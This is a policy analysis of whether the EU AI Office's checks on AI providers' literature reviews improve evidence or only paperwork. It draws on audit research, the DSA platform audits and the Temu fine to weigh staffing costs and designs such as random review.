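Reviewing the external evidence in one Model Report should take about three working days. This assumes four hours for each of the four fixed risks, to compare the evidence with the risk estimate and the dates, and eight hours to write up the findings and questions.

Repeating part of the search for one risk takes longer. The table uses the earlier example, in which a reviewer finds 60 relevant papers, 15 of which the provider missed. The times are assumptions.

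| Task | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Design the search and run it in several databases | One day | 8 |
| Screen titles and abstracts | 600 at one minute each | 10 |
| Skim the likely papers | 90 at ten minutes each | 15 |
| Compare the results with the provider's list | Both lists are in a usable format | 2 |
| Read the papers that the provider missed | 15 at one hour each, by a biologist | 15 |
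| Write up the result | Under one day | 6 |
| Total | Seven days of eight hours | 56 |

Suppose there are ten providers, the middle of the range the chairs assumed, and each sends three reports a year, one for a new model and two six-monthly updates. If one person can spend 200 working days a year on this work, the effort would be as follows.

| Approach | Days a year | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
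| Read all 30 reports | 90 | About half |
| Read them all, and repeat one search per provider | 160 | Just under one |
| Read them all, and repeat the biological weapons search each time | 300 | One and a half |
| Read them all, and repeat all four searches each time | 930 | Nearly five |

Even if every task took twice as long, reading everything and repeating one search per provider would take fewer than two people. This estimate leaves out the work of lawyers who draft formal requests and any disputes with companies over the results. A single serious dispute could take more time than all the reading. If the threshold of 10^25 operations covered 200 models with two reports each, reading alone would take six people.

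A shortage of staff is therefore a weaker reason for not checking providers' searches than it first appears, as long as the number of providers stays small. The shortage of specialists matters more. Repeating ten searches a year on biological weapons would take only about 19 days of a biologist's time, which a panel member or a hired expert could provide. But cyber-attacks, manipulation and loss of control would each need a different specialist. Loss of control may be the hardest to staff, because many of the people who know that literature best work for the providers or used to.

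## Whether closer checking improves the evidence or only the paperwork

Suppose the AI Office starts asking every provider for search logs. A year later, a provider that used to describe its literature review in one sentence files a 30-page appendix on biological weapons. It lists four databases, 14 search strings, the 600 papers that staff screened, the 120 they kept and a reason for rejecting each of the others. The appendix meets the request, but the official reading it can't tell whether the provider's biologists now search better or its staff have just learned what the Office likes to see.

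A detailed log is decent evidence of a real search when nobody requires one, because few people would write one for show. Once officials reward logs, providers have a reason to produce them no matter how well they searched, so logs become less informative as the AI Office starts to rely on them. The search itself may improve, stay the same or get worse. Spending five minutes explaining each of the 480 rejections would take 40 hours, which a biologist could have spent reading.

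### How a poor search gets a good record

Closer checking can improve the paperwork without improving the evidence, even if nobody is dishonest. A compliance team might draw up a template so that staff treat every risk alike. If the template has three lines for databases, staff will tend to search three databases, and they probably won't phone the author of a worrying preprint unless there is a line for that too. The next year, someone may copy the entry and change the dates.

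Providers might also hire consultants, who could sell much the same review to several of them. If that review missed a study, all of those providers would miss it, yet their files would look professional and be consistent with one another. Because the Code defines best practice as what providers accept, the consultants' review could become the standard officials use to judge other providers' reviews.

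A longer reference list is harder to check, even when every reference is relevant. An official with half a day per risk can properly check a much smaller share of 400 papers than of 120. A paper that contradicts the provider's rating is also easier to overlook in the longer list, whether or not anyone meant to hide it.

Lawyers have good reason to vet the wording, because the Commission can fine a provider for an incorrect or misleading answer, and the safest sentence is one that can't be wrong. A biologist might write, "We found two studies in which beginners learned faster than we expected, and we had no time to follow them up." After two rounds of edits, this could become "Staff considered relevant literature on skill acquisition." The new sentence is true, but it omits the unexpected results and the lack of follow-up, which were the most useful information in the file for the official.

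### How writing things down improves a search

The same paperwork can also make people search better. A biologist who has to write down her search terms may notice that they are all in English. If she has to explain why she stopped, she may run another search rather than write that she ran out of time. Her colleagues can later start from her log instead of repeating her work. If her manager wants to cut the review short, she can also point to the regulator's demand.

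In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed psychological research on whether people think harder when they must explain themselves. They concluded that accountability encourages self-critical thinking mainly when people know, before they form an opinion, that they will have to justify it. The audience also needs to be well informed, want accuracy, care how people reached their judgement and not have made its own views known. People who know what the audience wants tend to give it that, and people who have already made up their minds tend to defend themselves.

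Much of this research took place in laboratories, without lawyers or release deadlines. If its findings apply to AI providers, timing matters a great deal. A biologist who knows before she starts that a specialist may question her search will probably search more carefully, while one who is questioned only afterwards will mostly defend what she did. Publishing an exact list of what a good log contains also has a drawback, because providers would then know what the checkers want to see.

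### Power's "rituals of verification"

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, made the best-known case for pessimism in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). He described an "audit explosion" in Britain, where the habits of financial auditing had spread to hospitals, universities and many other bodies.

Power argues that expert work is difficult to judge. An outsider can rarely see whether a doctor treats patients well, so auditors check the hospital's own system for controlling quality instead, which Power called the "control of control". To pass such a check, an organisation must first make itself auditable by creating the records and indicators that auditors know how to read. The auditors then give the public comfort about the system, but this may provide little evidence about the treatment. When something goes wrong anyway, people usually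 call for more audits instead of asking what the earlier ones achieved.

Power described two ways auditing fails. In "decoupling", the organisation keeps auditors busy with a separate layer of paperwork while the real work goes on as before. In "colonisation", the audit changes the real work for the worse, because people do what they can document.

With decoupling, a compliance officer at the provider would write the search log while the biologists kept reading whatever they read before. Colonisation is harder to spot. The biologists might search only the databases that export a tidy list of results and stop asking colleagues at conferences what has worried them lately, which would make the search worse even though the log was accurate.

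Power's argument may explain too much. Checks that leave the work unchanged count as decoupling, and a critic can call any change they cause colonisation. Neither term covers a check that makes people work better, and whether that happens has to be measured.

### A test on American factories

Lori Bennear studied a similar question in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007). Fourteen US states had passed laws that required factories to study how they used toxic chemicals and plan how to cut pollution. The laws set no emissions targets and required no particular technology, so a factory could in principle have written a plan without acting on it.

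Bennear followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants through their yearly reports to a public federal register of toxic releases. She compared plants in states with planning laws with plants elsewhere, before and after the laws took effect. Plants under the laws cut their releases by roughly 30% more than the others and were more likely to take steps to prevent pollution at its source. The effect lasted about six years, after which she found no clear difference.

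So a duty to plan and document can change what firms do. The comparison isn't perfect, since plants report their own releases, and states that pass such laws may differ from other states in ways that also reduce pollution. The effect may have faded because plants made the cheap improvements first, or because their later plans became copies of the earlier ones.

AI providers have weaker reasons than factories do to take such planning seriously. A factory that finds a way to use less solvent often saves money, while a provider that finds an alarming study may have to run more tests and delay a release. Anyone could also look up a plant's releases in the register, but nobody publishes a yearly figure for how much relevant evidence a provider missed.

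### Risk reports by online platforms

The closest EU case is the Digital Services Act (DSA). Every year, it requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess the systemic risks of their services, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to fundamental rights. They must also hire an independent auditor to check their compliance with the law.

The first DSA audit reports, on 19 platforms and search engines, came out at the end of 2024. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025), from the DSA Observatory, a research group in Amsterdam, reviews all of them. Auditors had little guidance on what a good risk assessment was, so they mostly checked procedures. They looked at whether a platform had documented a formal process, linked each risk to a safeguard, and produced paperwork that broadly matched the law. Most of their opinions on risk assessment and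 mitigation were positive or positive with comments, and X was the only provider to receive any negative ones.

These auditors weren't simply lenient. According to Compact, every 2024 report except Wikipedia's contained at least one negative conclusion. In the second round, by the audit firm KPMG's count, 43% of reports had a negative opinion on a rule about promptly telling users of decisions and how to contest them. An auditor can check that by opening a sample of notices. The rounds differ, and platforms may be better at assessing risks than at sending notices. But the pattern would also fit auditors who are strict where they can measure and turn to procedure where they can't.

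The standards were also loose in other ways. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) notes that platforms had defined some of the compliance benchmarks themselves. The DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares how eight platforms let influencers declare advertising. Auditors found all eight compliant, although the auditors seemed to understand the duty differently and checked it with varying rigour. Auditors can become more demanding, however. Google (2025) responded to recommendations on risk assessment and risk mitigation from its second audit, and the law requires recommendations only where an opinion is not fully positive.

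Campaign groups looked more at the substance of the platforms' own risk reports. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2026) studied three rounds of reports from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, focusing on fundamental rights. EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* summarises the results. Reports often ran to more than 100 pages, but platforms frequently gave no evidence for their claims about risks and safeguards, and some of their metrics were irrelevant. Platforms mentioned consulting civil society and affected communities but did not make clear how this had influenced the risks they identified. ECNL also saw some progress.

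*From First to Second Iteration* (2026), by the democracy organisations Liberties and EPD, compares what platforms said about elections and public debate in their first two rounds of yearly reports. After a year of criticism, including their own, the organisations found "no meaningful evolution" in how platforms described and addressed these threats. They had recommended changes themselves, so they may be quick to conclude that platforms ignored them. They also had only the published reports, and a platform can improve its practice without describing it well. Even so, their finding counts against the idea that yearly reporting steadily improves the evidence, since platforms knew that auditors, campaigners and the Commission would all read the second round.

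### Temu's general information

In July 2025, the European Commission reached a preliminary finding against the Chinese online marketplace Temu. According to the EU, Temu's October 2024 risk assessment was inaccurate and relied on "general industry information" instead of details of its own marketplace (Fortune, 2025). In many weak literature reviews, staff may similarly collect respectable sources on the general subject without connecting them to the company's product.

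To test Temu's assessment, the Commission had an independent testing organisation buy products on Temu without saying who they were for. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), a very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests. A high percentage of the baby toys posed medium to high safety risks, for instance because they contained chemicals above the legal limits or had parts that could choke a child. Officials also used data from customs and product safety authorities, Temu's replies to two requests for information, and information from third parties.

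On 28 May 2026, the Commission confirmed the breach and fined Temu €200 million. It found that Temu had based its risk assessment on general information about online retail instead of evidence about its own service, "including public reports and testing". It also found that Temu had seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal items, and had not properly assessed how its recommendations and paid influencers could spread them. None of these published reasons depends on how many hours Temu's staff spent on the assessment or how they kept their records.

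Some of the evidence had been available outside Temu. *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the consumer organisation BEUC filed complaints in May 2024, five months before Temu's assessment. In February 2025, BEUC published tests that found toys containing chemicals linked to reproductive harm at up to 240 times the legal limit. Temu called the fine disproportionate and said the decision concerned its first assessment and didn't reflect its current systems.

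Temu then had to propose a remedy, and in August 2026 it submitted a plan with five measures, including a risk assessment specific to its service and reliable metrics for whether its safeguards work. On 24 September, the board of national regulators called the measures "partially adequate" and warned that the plan lacked detail, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas acepta el plan de Temu* (2026). The Commission accepted the plan anyway on 26 October, with added instructions on how to apply it. *Kommission akzeptiert Temus DSA-Aktionsplan* (2026) notes that the Commission's announcement names no metrics or interim targets. An independent auditor will check the measures afterwards.

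Temu says its method of assessing risks has developed considerably since 2024, Hancock reports in *EU nimmt Temu-Plan zur Beilegung des Digital-Services-Act-Streits an*. But a better assessment doesn't by itself make the toys on Temu safer. On 17 November, the Commission issued another preliminary finding, this time that Temu's safeguards include ineffective product checks, weak content moderation and an ineffective system of sanctions (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*). Temu could still change the Commission's mind before a final decision.

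### Where the comparison with AI models fails

Officials could test Temu's assessment because unsafe chargers are common and cheap to buy. Biological attacks can't be sampled this way, so the nearest equivalent is to ask a model for dangerous laboratory instructions and have specialists judge the answers. That takes longer and doesn't show how many people would use the instructions. The comparison with Temu works best for harmful manipulation, because researchers can talk to a chatbot many times, much as the testers bought many toys.

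Temu had general information but too little about its own service, while the provider in the example has forty pages of tests on its own model and one sentence about everything else. The Temu decision therefore suggests that outside evidence can't replace specific evidence, but it doesn't show how much outside evidence is enough when the specific evidence is good.

Outsiders can also read more under the DSA. Platforms publish their risk reports and audits, although Compact notes that Temu's audit report was missing when the second round came out in late 2025. Signatories to the Code publish only summaries, and only where necessary. If campaigners are still asking for evidence after three rounds of public reports and paid audits, the Code is unlikely to do better with fewer readers unless there is some other check.

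AI models also change faster than marketplaces. Temu has until late February 2027 to complete its interim assessment, about 28 months after the faulty one, and an AI provider would probably replace its model more than once in that time. Most inquiries also don't get as far as Temu's. When KPMG counted, 58 requests for information under the DSA had led to 15 investigations, only one of which had ended in a fine.

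### Designs that leave less room for box-ticking

The AI Office could pick one claim from a Model Report, such as "we found no reported cases", and request the raw search results within a few days. A provider can export saved results in minutes, but would struggle to invent a convincing set by the deadline, complete with dates, duplicates and results that led nowhere.

A deadline of a few days is hard for a small firm to meet if its biologist is on holiday. It also fits poorly with the Code, which lets signatories compile records on request. An AI Office official could ask for existing files within a week and allow longer for explanations. Some providers would respond by keeping polished documents ready for every risk, which would add paperwork. Surprise doesn't guarantee cooperation either. In December 2025, the Commission inspected Temu in Ireland without notice under a separate law on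 foreign subsidies. The law firm Sorainen (2026) reports the Commission's preliminary view that Temu failed to comply with several requests for information and documents.

The AI Office could also choose risks for deep review at random, so that providers can't avoid review by writing a good account. Suppose ten providers each search for evidence on four risks, and the AI Office repeats ten of the 40 searches every year. Each search has a one in four chance of review each year, so a provider that always searches poorly for one risk has about a 42% chance of avoiding review of that search for three years (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75).

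There is good evidence that random inspections make workplaces safer. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 randomly inspected Californian workplaces with 409 similar ones that weren't chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. But it takes a specialist to notice that a provider has left out a relevant paper, which is harder to spot than an unguarded machine. Random selection would also assign scarce specialists to minor risks. The AI Office could reduce this by checking evidence on biological weapons more often, but providers would then know where to put their effort.

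An official can also ask what the evidence changed. She might request three findings that altered a test, a risk estimate or a safeguard, with the date of each change. A provider could keep a perfect log and still have no such findings to show. Campaigners couldn't tell from the platforms' reports on their consultations what the evidence had changed. The answer is difficult to fake because the dates must match the test plans and the earlier drafts of the risk estimate.

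A good search sometimes changes nothing, particularly when the previous one was good too. If officials treat "nothing changed" as a bad answer, staff will produce changes to report. They might delay an obvious test so they can credit it to the literature review, or slightly adjust an estimate in a direction that has no consequences for the provider. It would help if officials accepted "nothing changed" from a provider that can name the finding that came closest to changing its risk assessment and explain why it didn't.

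Publishing what reviewers found, rather than the provider's own account, would let other scientists spot gaps that both the provider and the reviewers had missed. It would also show providers how their searches compare with their rivals', which they now have little way of knowing. For biological weapons, however, a published list of overlooked papers could help an attacker. The AI Office could instead publish totals, for example that four of ten searches had missed an important paper. But with so few providers, readers might guess which four, and companies that expect embarrassment will argue harder over every finding.

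### The fear of writing things down

All four designs depend on notes that staff make while they work, but they also give companies reasons to make fewer of them. If a biologist writes, "Worrying study, set aside because of the deadline," and someone later uses the model to cause harm, that note could become the most damaging evidence in a court case. A careful lawyer might tell staff to discuss such papers by phone, or to run the whole review through the legal department to keep it confidential. The Code's drafters had a similar worry when they dropped a rule on internal release decisions.

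Power returned to this problem in *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004), arguing that professionals increasingly manage a secondary risk, the risk to their own reputations, which makes them defensive and less willing to use their judgement. A biologist in that position might search widely but record only what nobody could hold against her. The record would then understate the search, which is the opposite of the problem in the example.

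The AI Office could make candour less risky for providers by treating a recorded mistake more leniently than a missing record. It might, for instance, commit in its guidance to weigh honest notes in a provider's favour when it sets a fine, and to count missing notes against a signatory that promised to keep track of its decisions. Some companies would exploit this by searching carelessly and recording it frankly, so the leniency could not extend to repeated faults. The commitment would also cover only the AI Office's own decisions. A company's lawyers will also worry about courts, including those in the United States, where an injured person's lawyers may be able to demand the same notes.
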